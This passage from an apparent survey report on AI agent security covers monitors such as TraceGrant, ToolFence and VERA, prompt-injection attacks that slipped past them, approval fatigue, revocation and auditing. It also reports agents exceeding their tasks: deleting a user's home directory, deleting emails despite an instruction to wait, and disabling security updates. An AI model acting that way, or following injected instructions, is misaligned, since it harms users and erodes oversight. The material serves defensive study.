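There are no comparable figures for AGATE. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve scenarios involving business tools, such as a refund that depends on a forged approval. In one harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the targeted call in 2 of the 12. One was the mailbox deletion, and the other was a legitimate message. In another harness, where AGATE could only record what happened, the agent made the call in all 12. The two harnesses differed in other ways, including the instructions that reached the agent, so the gap doesn't measure AGATE's effect.

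The effect on ordinary work is clearer. AGATE blocked something in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocked actions, five reused text from one file in another, as much office work does. Two involved files that happened to share a name, and one matched a rule correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result, or how much delay the live checks add.

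### Forbidden actions that remained possible

An attack success rate counts the harm that occurred. If a model ignores an injected instruction, the attack fails whether or not a monitor is present, and a weak monitor gets credit for the model's behaviour. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also count the unauthorized effects that the controls would still have allowed. They write the requirement as

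$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $P$ is the approved policy.
- $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice.
- $\mathcal{E}$ gives every effect that those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes it.
- $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's own terms.
- $[\![P]\!]$ is everything the policy permits.

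Suppose Ana approves one email to one customer, but the credential that reaches the mail server grants general permission to send mail. If nothing else restricts the recipient, the condition fails even if the agent sends the email Ana approved.

The TraceGrant tests show that attack success rates can understate how much a monitor's checks matter. When Liao and colleagues removed the checks on individual calls, attacks succeeded in only 0.76% of AgentDojo cases. They then sent 82 forbidden calls straight to the weakened monitor, including calls with values from the wrong source, calls out of order and repeated calls. It allowed 88.6% of them, while the complete system refused all 82.

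The same caution applies to the hardest test, which used 100 attacks designed with full knowledge of TraceGrant. Two succeeded. The monitor explicitly refused a call in 12 cases, and in 39 the agent used the high-risk tool but stayed within the task's limits. In the other 47, the attack never led to a high-risk call, partly because of how the model responded to it. The 98% of attacks that failed is therefore not a measure of how often the monitor catches forbidden calls.

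Li and colleagues also tested permissions directly, with 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones. They started with a rule that checked only whether the tool was permitted, then added one check at a time.

| Checks in force | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 89% |
| Also the source of sensitive values | 81% |
| Also the stage of the task | 41% |
| Also the number of uses | 2% |

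None of these versions blocked a legitimate call. The size of each drop depends on the mix of calls, because the researchers deliberately added repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage. The first row still matters because many companies control their agents today with a list of permitted tools. Checking the source of values mattered more in full attacks than it appears to here. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing that check raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

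Neither group tried every forbidden call that its controls might allow. Doing so would require an independent statement of what each test task permits. Zhou and Zhang propose building tests with such statements, and withdrawing permissions or causing timeouts partway through to expose coordination failures as well.

### When a language model writes the policy

A language model writes the contract in TraceGrant and ToolFence and the program in CaMeL. If the model gets the policy wrong, the monitor still enforces it strictly.

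A policy that is too narrow stops legitimate work. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's way of adding permissions partway through a task, the share of ASB tasks that Llama completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. Attack success barely changed. The initial policy had evidently left out steps that many tasks needed.

A policy that is too loose is more dangerous because nothing appears to go wrong. In one of the two attacks that beat TraceGrant, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The attacker had added a new account number to the notice. The contract limited which payment the agent could change and by how much, but it didn't cover the optional recipient field. TraceGrant certified the change and then confirmed that the bank had carried it out as authorized.

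Liao and colleagues had checked for loose contracts by comparing the generated ones with reference contracts that independent annotators wrote for each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Five generated contracts were stricter than the reference and none were looser. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't settle the question the rent case raises, which is whether the reference contracts themselves covered every optional field that matters.

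In the other successful attack, the contract was fine. The user asked the agent to pay a bill from a particular file, and the attacker had changed the account number in that file. The number came from the source the user had named, but knowing where a value came from doesn't establish that it is true. The shop would have the same problem if Ana told the agent to reply to whatever address the ticket gave. All five unauthorized calls that ToolFence's full set of checks allowed came from a similar task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Accounts departments have dealt with this fraud for years by ringing the supplier on a number they already have. Liao and colleagues suggest equivalent checks, such as comparing a second source or asking the user to confirm the change.

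People also write bad rules. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, an automated search for ways around lists of forbidden commands. It found bypasses for between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi also observes that the enforcement methods in his review all assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy.

### Gaps around the monitor

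Even a correct policy protects only the actions that pass through the monitor. AGATE holds direct edits to an agent's protected memory files until someone reviews them, but a shell command could make the same change without that review. In one harness, Zhang and colleagues recorded an effect about 25 seconds after the tool reported that it had finished, and AGATE's log had no matching event.

The monitor also depends on an accurate account of what each tool does. In Fides, trusted code around each tool assigns the labels, so a wrong label does as much harm as in Cloudflare's design. ToolFence has a language model classify tools from their descriptions during set-up, and a misclassification would affect every later task that uses the tool.

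Descriptions also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or arguments. A parcel-tracking tool that did this would pass every check in the shop's monitor while sending customers' addresses to a company nobody had approved. They suggest keeping a description of what each tool can read, send and change, and comparing it with the tool's behaviour after every update. This is hard for a service whose code the shop can't inspect.

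### Attacks the tests leave out

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents in July 2026 and found that researchers almost never tested isolation, which confines an agent, and access control, which limits its permissions, on the same benchmark. A comparison by Liao and colleagues partly fills that gap. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.0% of the time against IsolateGPT, which keeps applications in separate compartments, close to the 1.5% against Progent. Liao and colleagues did not test the two defenses together, although a company could well use both.

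Rashidi's more serious complaint is that designers test their defences mostly against attacks they wrote themselves. He proposes using ShellSieve's bypasses as a harder test for access-control systems. Some of AGATE's scenarios are based on published software flaws, which partly addresses his complaint, but the scenarios that follow those flaws most closely ran without AGATE. For those, the paper only explains how AGATE's checks would apply.

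Agents also overreach when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi cites a study in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated the limits of the task, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. None of the access-control papers in his review addressed this. A contract for the task ought to help, since it blocks any email or refund that the request didn't call for. But the model that writes the contract works from the same request as the agent, and if an employee types "sort out ticket 812", the model has little information about which actions to allow.

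## Can people approve, stop and reconstruct what an agent does?

When a request is vague, the harness can check with the person who made it. Before the support agent refunds an order or emails a customer, the harness can pause and ask Ana to approve or deny the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production relied on some form of approval. How much this protects the shop depends on how many prompts Ana gets and what she can learn from each one.

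### 3,600 decisions a day

Okta sells software meant to replace most of these prompts. To estimate how many there might be, it assumes that an agent performs 5,000 operations a minute and that 5 in every 10,000 need review because they delete data, move money or do something similarly sensitive.

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = 2.5 \text{ decisions a minute}$$

That is 150 decisions an hour, or 3,600 a day for an agent that never stops. Okta based the speed on language model providers' rate limits, so it describes a very busy system. An agent working at a hundredth of that speed would need 36 decisions a day, which one person could manage.

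In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers as they approved or denied agents' requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 33 to 39 seconds when the prompt included the task's history. At Okta's rate of 2.5 decisions a minute, one person would spend about 41 seconds of every minute on bare prompts. Prompts with enough evidence for a proper decision would require at least 83 seconds of work every minute, so one person could not keep up.

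### Approving by habit

Consent fatigue sets in well before that point. People who see the same kind of prompt repeatedly start approving it without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless.

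An experiment in the August article provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People who click fastest may also reach their fiftieth prompt soonest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't count on a person to catch a rare dangerous command among many routine ones.

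People seem to pay more attention when they review a larger piece of work. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual prompts, although some may just have wanted a different plan. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. They approved about a third of it, compared with 97% of individual prompts in Claude Code. But their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain some of that shift.

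Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One such prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

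Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review the riskier actions and block those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

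### What the prompt leaves out

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the permission prompt would make a careful person refuse.

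The volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
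| The same facts, arranged to bring out the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts.

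These results suggest that human approval has some value when the approver can see the task's history, whereas Pandey and colleagues gave it zero. But half the requests in the test were unsafe, far more than real approvers encounter, and a session of 12 decisions is too short to cause much fatigue. Even under these favourable conditions, approvers with the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

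### Approving one action and getting another

An informed approval is worthless if the agent does something else. Consent integrity means the action that runs is exactly the one the person saw and approved. Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for it. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must apply only to that exact action. They borrow the second condition from European payment rules, under which a payer's code is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

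The mismatch can begin with the prompt. If the agent writes the description, it can ask Ana to approve an email to her manager and leave out the blind copy to a stranger. Kodathala and colleagues gave a case like this to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when separate software built the prompt from the actual call. Across the wider test, prompts built from the actual call raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers did not test human approvers.

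The action can also change after approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explains that software turns a request into a goal, then a plan, then a tool call with specific details, and an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. They could test eight for this fault, and four had it. They propose that a gateway outside the agent's reach store the call, show it to the approver and then run only the stored copy.

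A user who approves the exact command an agent runs may still not know what it will do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol filled in a folder name wrongly and deleted a user's home directory. A system could have required the user to approve the exact command, but the user could not have known from the command alone which files it would delete.

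The same paper describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to the safety director at Meta Superintelligence. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she said it deleted the emails because it lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history. A rule that exists only in the agent's context can disappear this way, so the harness needs to enforce it.

### An emergency brake

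Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a usage study in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent approve its own steps, but also interrupted it more often. Interruption works when somebody is watching and the harm takes minutes. It would not have helped with the Replit deletion, which took seconds.

Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that an authorized person at every company should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He compares advanced models to powerful employees, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control without being malicious. Companies already handle that risk by verifying employees' identities, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella wants them to do the same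 with models, and to keep the controls outside the model so that it can't bypass them.

Microsoft sells both AI agents and software for controlling them, so the argument suits its business, but comparing agents to employees works well for access. The comparison is weaker on deterrence. An employee who considers stealing customer records risks losing her job and perhaps going to prison, and she can steal only so much in a few hours. A company can't dismiss or prosecute an agent, and it may be running hundreds of copies with the same fault. Limits on access therefore have to prevent some of the harm that fear of punishment prevents among employees.

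To stop an agent, the model must stop producing text, the harness must refuse any waiting tool calls, and the services must stop accepting the agent's credentials. Someone then has to deal with the half-finished task. If Ana stops the support agent after it issues the refund but before it records the refund on the ticket, a colleague may pay the customer again.

### What keeps running after revocation

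Revocation means withdrawing authority before it would otherwise end. The simplest substitute is a token that expires quickly, because nobody has to notify the services. Okta's product issues tokens that last five to fifteen minutes. Where an employee can cancel a token early, it helps if the login service sends other services a shared revocation signal when it ends a session or disables an account. The OpenID Foundation maintains a standard for these signals, called the Shared Signals Framework.

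Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a formula for the number of operations an agent might still perform after someone withdraws its authority:

$$v\,(\mathrm{TTL}+\delta)$$

Here $v$ is the agent's speed, $\mathrm{TTL}$ is how long a service may keep relying on information it already has, and $\delta$ is how long the notice takes to arrive. At Okta's 5,000 operations a minute, a token that nobody can cancel would allow up to 25,000 operations if it lasted five minutes and 75,000 if it lasted fifteen. If every service received a notice within two seconds and kept no stored decisions, the maximum would be about 167.

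Both methods cancel a token, a session or an account, but when several agents share a helper, the shop may want to remove only one agent's access to it. Suppose the support agent and a returns agent are both allowed to use the refund agent, which uses a fraud checker. If the shop withdraws the support agent's permission to use the refund agent, a system that cuts off everything downstream would also disable the refund agent and the fraud checker, stopping returns unnecessarily.

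A system can also cut too little. Suppose the support agent uses the shop's parcel agent, which passes work to the courier's agent. If the shop cuts the first link but searches only its own records, it will disable the parcel agent and miss the courier's agent.

VERA, a design for cutting single links, avoids both mistakes by disabling only the agents that have lost every source of authority:

$$T(e,G)=\mathrm{reach}(G)\setminus \mathrm{reach}(G\setminus\{e\})$$

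$G$ is the network of delegations, $e$ is the link to remove, and $\mathrm{reach}$ gives every agent that has an unbroken path from someone entitled to grant authority. $T$ is the set of agents that lose every such path when $e$ is removed. In the refund example, $T$ is empty because the returns agent still provides a path.

If the shop cuts both links to the refund agent at once, it has to calculate the effect of removing them together. If it calculated each removal separately, it would treat the other link as still working each time, and the refund agent would keep its authority.

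Liu and colleagues replayed LangGraph workflows. In 320 cases, a shared agent had lost one source of authority but still had another. VERA left the agent working in all 320, while cutting everything below the link disabled it every time. VERA's score follows from its own definition of a correct result, so the frequency with which agents share helpers is more useful evidence. Of 47 workflow diagrams the researchers extracted from open-source applications, 31 contained at least one step that several others led to, so the problem is probably common.

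VERA assumes that an agent should keep its permission as long as one delegation path survives. That rule is wrong if an attacker controls the refund agent, because the shop should then disable the agent entirely. The refund agent might also finish the support agent's old request using the permission it still has from the returns agent, unless each request identifies the delegation behind it. VERA relies on other systems to deliver notices, so it doesn't shorten $\delta$.

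| Method | Who loses access | Sub-agents that may continue | Queued messages and copied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The holder, when the token expires | Those with tokens of their own | Remain |
| Shared signal | The account or session, as each service acts on the notice | Those using services that miss the notice or can't link them to the session | Remain, unless a service also cancels queued work |
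| VERA | Every agent without a surviving path, once services have the notice | Those with another source of authority | Remain |

None of the three retrieves data that has already been shared. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that shares a user's address while trying to book a restaurant. If the booking fails and the assistant tries elsewhere, the first business still has the address, and withdrawing consent won't get it back. A message waiting in a queue is easier to deal with, because Zhou and Zhang's advice to recheck authority as a workflow changes applies to it. But the mail service needs a cancel command, and somebody has to know that the message is there.

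### Connecting three logs to one task

Suppose a customer complains that the shop emailed his home address to a stranger the day before. The ticket system logged a read, the customer database a lookup, and the mail server a message. If ten copies of the support agent were working under the same name at the time, matching timestamps may not be enough to connect the lookup to the message. Raut gives this as a reason for his token fields, since ordinary logs record single operations but not why they occurred or for whom.

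Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five questions that an investigator must be able to answer. For the misdirected email, the shop would need something like this:

| Question | What the shop needs to record |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The recipient, the message, the customer record it came from and the result |
| In what context? | The task number, earlier attempts, blocked calls and approvals |
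| Did it follow the rules? | The rules in force and every detail they depend on |
| Who was responsible? | Ana, the particular copy of the agent, any agents in between and any approver |
| Is the record genuine? | A signature or other protection against later changes |

The second row is the easiest to neglect. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer can't see that the first attempt was blocked or that the agent may have reworded it to get around the rule. Missing details can also make a rule impossible to check. If the shop requires approval before an address leaves the company but its logs don't record approvals, the other entries can't show whether the agent complied.

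*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends an identifier for each running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart. It also recommends assigning responsibility to roles in advance. Ana's name in a log doesn't prove she was at fault, because the prompt she approved may have been misleading. The shop might make one manager responsible for the agent's permissions and another for the wording of its prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records consistent across them. When the shop's agent and the courier's agent work together, the companies may first have to agree on who runs that software.

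Protecting the record doesn't have to slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Why not ask the agent?

When an agent explains why it sent an email, the model generates the explanation as new text, which may be right but need not match whatever produced the action. Attackers can also influence such explanations, as Silverlock warns. Nadella therefore wants companies to be able to reproduce how a result came about without relying on the model's explanation. Anthropic's automated reviewer similarly receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of Claude's comments, because those comments might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe.

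The Singapore Consensus still recommends recording an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. An investigator can check parts of that reasoning against other records. If the agent wrote that it took the address from customer 4417's record, the database log should contain that lookup, and a missing lookup would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the agent's explanation.

Detailed logs also put privacy at risk. A full record of the support agent's work would gather customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps health problems in one place, where people without access to the customer database could read them. It would also document much of Ana's working day. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how companies collect, keep and redact evidence, and that limit conflicts with protection against tampering. If a customer asks the shop to delete his address, the shop can't remove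 it from a log designed so that nobody can change an entry.

The shop could store the address separately and put only a reference to it in the protected log. It could then delete the address and still prove that the agent had sent a message at 9:20 for ticket 812. But an investigator could no longer check whether the message had gone to the right person, so the shop would have to estimate how long complaints usually take to arrive before deleting the address.

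### Which actions are worth a person's time?

The most useful tests of an action are whether people can undo it and how much it affects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. Anthropic uses both tests to score harm. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Despite its results with the automated reviewer, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

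For the shop, the tests might work out like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one customer | Adding a note to a ticket: no approval | Sending an address to a new recipient: approve the exact message |
| Affects many customers | Changing prices across the website: approve the plan and set limits | Permanently deleting customer records: approve the exact list, or withhold the permission |

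Approving a plan suits the bottom-left case because people appear to read plans more carefully, and the shop can restore the old prices if a detail is wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which users already approve the plan instead of each step. Approving only the plan is too loose for permanent deletion, where a single wrong detail may do all the harm.

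Applying the tests takes some judgement. Every email is irreversible, but if Ana had to approve each reply to a customer's registered address, she would soon click without reading, and software can check the address more reliably than she can. The scale test also has to cover the running total. If refunds over £200 need approval, an agent could make fifty refunds of £40 without asking anyone, so the harness should prompt Ana when the day's total passes a limit.

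At 33 seconds each, 20 decisions a day would take Ana about 11 minutes. To check whether that time is useful, the shop could do what Anthropic did with its testers and occasionally replace a prompt with an obviously dangerous request that can't run, then count how many she refuses.

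## Do existing security frameworks cover agents?

Deciding which actions need a person's approval is ordinary risk management, and the shop could do it under whatever security framework it already uses. Specialists disagree about how much of the rest of agent security is also ordinary risk management. Some regard agents as another kind of software that companies can govern with least privilege, identity management and monitoring. Others argue that access rules written for people and fixed programs need a new unit of control, such as the task.

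### Old mistakes, made faster

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, makes the fullest official case for building on existing controls. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe five bad habits: people share their passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in configuration files, grant access too broadly, run agents under their own user accounts, and rely on approval prompts to catch mistakes. None of these habits began with agents. Even consent fatigue is older, since attackers have long bombarded people with login prompts until somebody taps "approve".

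Most of these habits already have a remedy. An agent can have its own identity and a short-lived token tied to a key. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission as specific as issuing one £40 refund, whereas an ordinary scope might cover all refunds.

This view is hard to dismiss because many companies haven't applied the controls they already have. Thieves used Drift's tokens for 12 days before anyone revoked them, and nearly half the organizations in Gravitee's survey ran agents on shared keys. Companies can fix both problems without a new theory of agents. Existing standards also come with working products and trained staff, which a new model would lack at first.

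Fisher and Galluzzo write that agents create novel challenges and that existing standards will have to evolve. They also warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw, or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

### Permission for a task

On the other side, *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) argues that companies picture one agent with a stable identity when they actually run thousands of short-lived copies a day, one for each click or trigger. Because the model makes a new plan every time, a credential for "the support agent" covers thousands of different jobs, and it may last fifteen minutes when the job took two. Artis would issue credentials to tasks instead, so that authority ends when the task does. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Artis warns against forcing agents into an identity model built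 for other kinds of software. Silverlock's design for Cloudflare also makes the task the unit of control.

The limits of what a permission can express are a stronger part of this argument than credential lifetimes, which a company can shorten. An administrator can list in advance what a support employee or a fixed program needs, but an agent's needs depend on the task and on what it reads along the way. Pandey and colleagues also proved that actions can break a rule about the whole job even if each one passes its own check, so some control has to keep track of the job.

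Readers commenting on NIST's post made similar points. One wrote that a company can know every identity and approve every authorization correctly, yet lose track of whether the agent is still doing what the user authorized. Another objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Several commenters were promoting their own designs.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Fisher and Galluzzo want credentials to be as short-lived as the agents that use them, and they point to transaction tokens, which can carry details of the task. Artis presents the task-based pattern as consistent with work by NIST and the IETF. Hardy argued for a similar idea in 1988, when he proposed tying a program's permission to the particular file it needed.

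They differ over how much work remains once a company has fixed the old mistakes. A company whose agents all share one key should start where NIST does, because it can't limit a task without knowing which agent is performing it. But breaking all five habits would not stop an agent with valid credentials from leaking data through a combination of permitted steps.

### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

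The most detailed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. One partner, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Risk | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
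| Design and configuration | The organization sets the agent up insecurely | The system checks permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's invented answer as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one caused it |

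Like NIST, broadly, the agencies want organizations to handle these risks within existing security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. But they add that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and that the relevant standards and security tools are immature.

Their simplest precaution is to limit which tasks agents are given. Organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should consider whether they could drop a repetitive task altogether. On a plain reading, this rules out the shop's support agent, because it reads home addresses and can obtain refunds. An agent that only sorted tickets by subject might be allowed, provided the tickets contained nothing sensitive. As the shop learned how that agent behaved, it could expand the agent's access in stages.

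For identity, the agencies recommend that organizations keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. They also recommend that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. These measures would help against stolen or forgotten credentials, but not against prompt injection.

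The agencies say an agent should receive extra rights only when a subtask needs them and lose them as soon as it ends. The agent must not change its own permissions, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies also suggest dividing the work between a "Reader", an "Actuator" that takes actions and an "Orchestrator" that coordinates them. If the shop did this, the agent that read strangers' tickets could not send email itself. It could still pass a malicious instruction to the agent that can, so the agencies also want strict controls on what agents hand to each other.

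The agencies advise monitoring an agent's memory, reasoning and tool calls as well as its final output. Several independent systems should check the agent's reports against the logs, and agents should not have permission to write to those logs. Any request to delete a log should need a person's approval, which would have stopped the patching agent in the agencies' example.

The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. The agencies suggest having several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement could provide little assurance. The agencies' examples of steps that may need a person include "network egress", meaning data leaving the organization's network. Every reply to a customer fits that description, so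 applying the advice literally would bring back consent fatigue.

The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations, with no order of priority and no test results. It works well as a checklist, but a small company couldn't use it to identify the ten measures that would prevent the most harm.

### Fresh checks and harmful combinations

The agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. They recommend verifying identity and authorization at every request, through a central decision point. This fixes stale permissions like the one in the courier example, as long as the decision point has current information.

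But rechecking each request doesn't by itself catch a harmful combination of requests. If a malicious ticket leads the shop's agent to look up a customer's home address and email it to a stranger, both requests can pass.

Some of the agencies' other advice could help. Applied to this case, it would work roughly as follows:

| Advice | Could it stop the email? |
|---|---|
| Compare the agent's current goal with the approved one | Only if the malicious ticket visibly changes the goal |
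| Flag behaviour that differs from a normal baseline | Perhaps, but this agent emails customers all day |
| Flag differences between what the agent says it will do and what it does | Not if the ticket has also misled the agent about its task |
| Confirm critical details against more than one source | Yes, if the shop treats the recipient as critical and checks the customer's record |
| Restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Only if a monitor notices before the email leaves |
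| Record which tools the agent used and what it retrieved | No, but an investigator could reconstruct the leak |

So the monitoring advice only partly closes the gap. The agencies ask for records of what an agent retrieved, but they don't say that the decision point must check those records before it allows the next action. They also don't ask for a running total of disclosures or for labels that stay with data as it moves. An organization could add all of these to a central decision point, since every request passes through it, but it could also follow the per-request advice fully with a decision point that keeps no history.

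The agencies recognize the wider problem. They warn that agents may chain tools together in unexpected sequences, and they call the analysis of individual components "insufficient". They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis and refer readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the method. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them, including actions that are dangerous only in some circumstances.

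For the shop, the loss would be a stranger getting a customer's address, and working back from that loss would lead to the rule against emailing an unverified address after opening a customer record. But analysts have to do this analysis before the agent runs, and it protects only against the combinations they think of. The agencies put the method in a chapter on future risks, although a company could use it now.

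### NIST's project is still at the planning stage

NIST is trying to turn general advice of this kind into working examples. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations from commercial products. The project would aim to show how existing identity standards apply to agents, and would end with a practice guide.

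Companies already use most of the standards under consideration, including OAuth and SPIFFE. A less familiar one, Next Generation Access Control, can change permissions in response to events. A company might use it to remove permissions partway through a task, much as Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet would. Existing standards may therefore support some controls on whole tasks, if someone writes the rules.

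The concept paper also goes beyond identity. Booth and colleagues want to track where prompts and data came from, so that policies can account for this when an agent acts. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. Patil and colleagues' test with the blood pressure monitor illustrates why that question is difficult. Much the same problems lead others to call for a new model, and NIST presents them as open.

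The project would begin with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The shop could therefore use the results for its support and refund agents, but probably not to decide whether to trust the courier's.

NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a summary of a conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). Spruce Systems (2026), one of the companies that have published their responses, recommends borrowing heavily from NIST's existing levels for how strongly people must prove their identity, then developing matching methods for agents. *NIST and AI agents*, a blog post about the response from the password manager 1Password, treats agent identity as a set of separate problems, from enrolling an agent to authenticating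 it (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in identity standards, and two responses are too few to represent the more than 600 that NIST received.

A separate part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has asked for information about securing agents more generally. In its reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026) points to a mismatch between the detailed answers that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organizations have deployed. If that is right, some apparent failures of the old frameworks occur because organizations have not put them in place.

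NIST finalized its general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026) and published a second post about agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. But the summary of Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still lists the demonstration project as "planned", so companies that deploy agents this winter will not have the practice guide.

### What the law requires

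The Five Eyes guidance and NIST's papers are voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe their guide as general material, not legal advice, and nobody can fine the shop just for ignoring it. The shop still has other legal duties. In the EU, for example, data protection law requires it to keep customers' personal data secure, whether an employee or an agent handles it.

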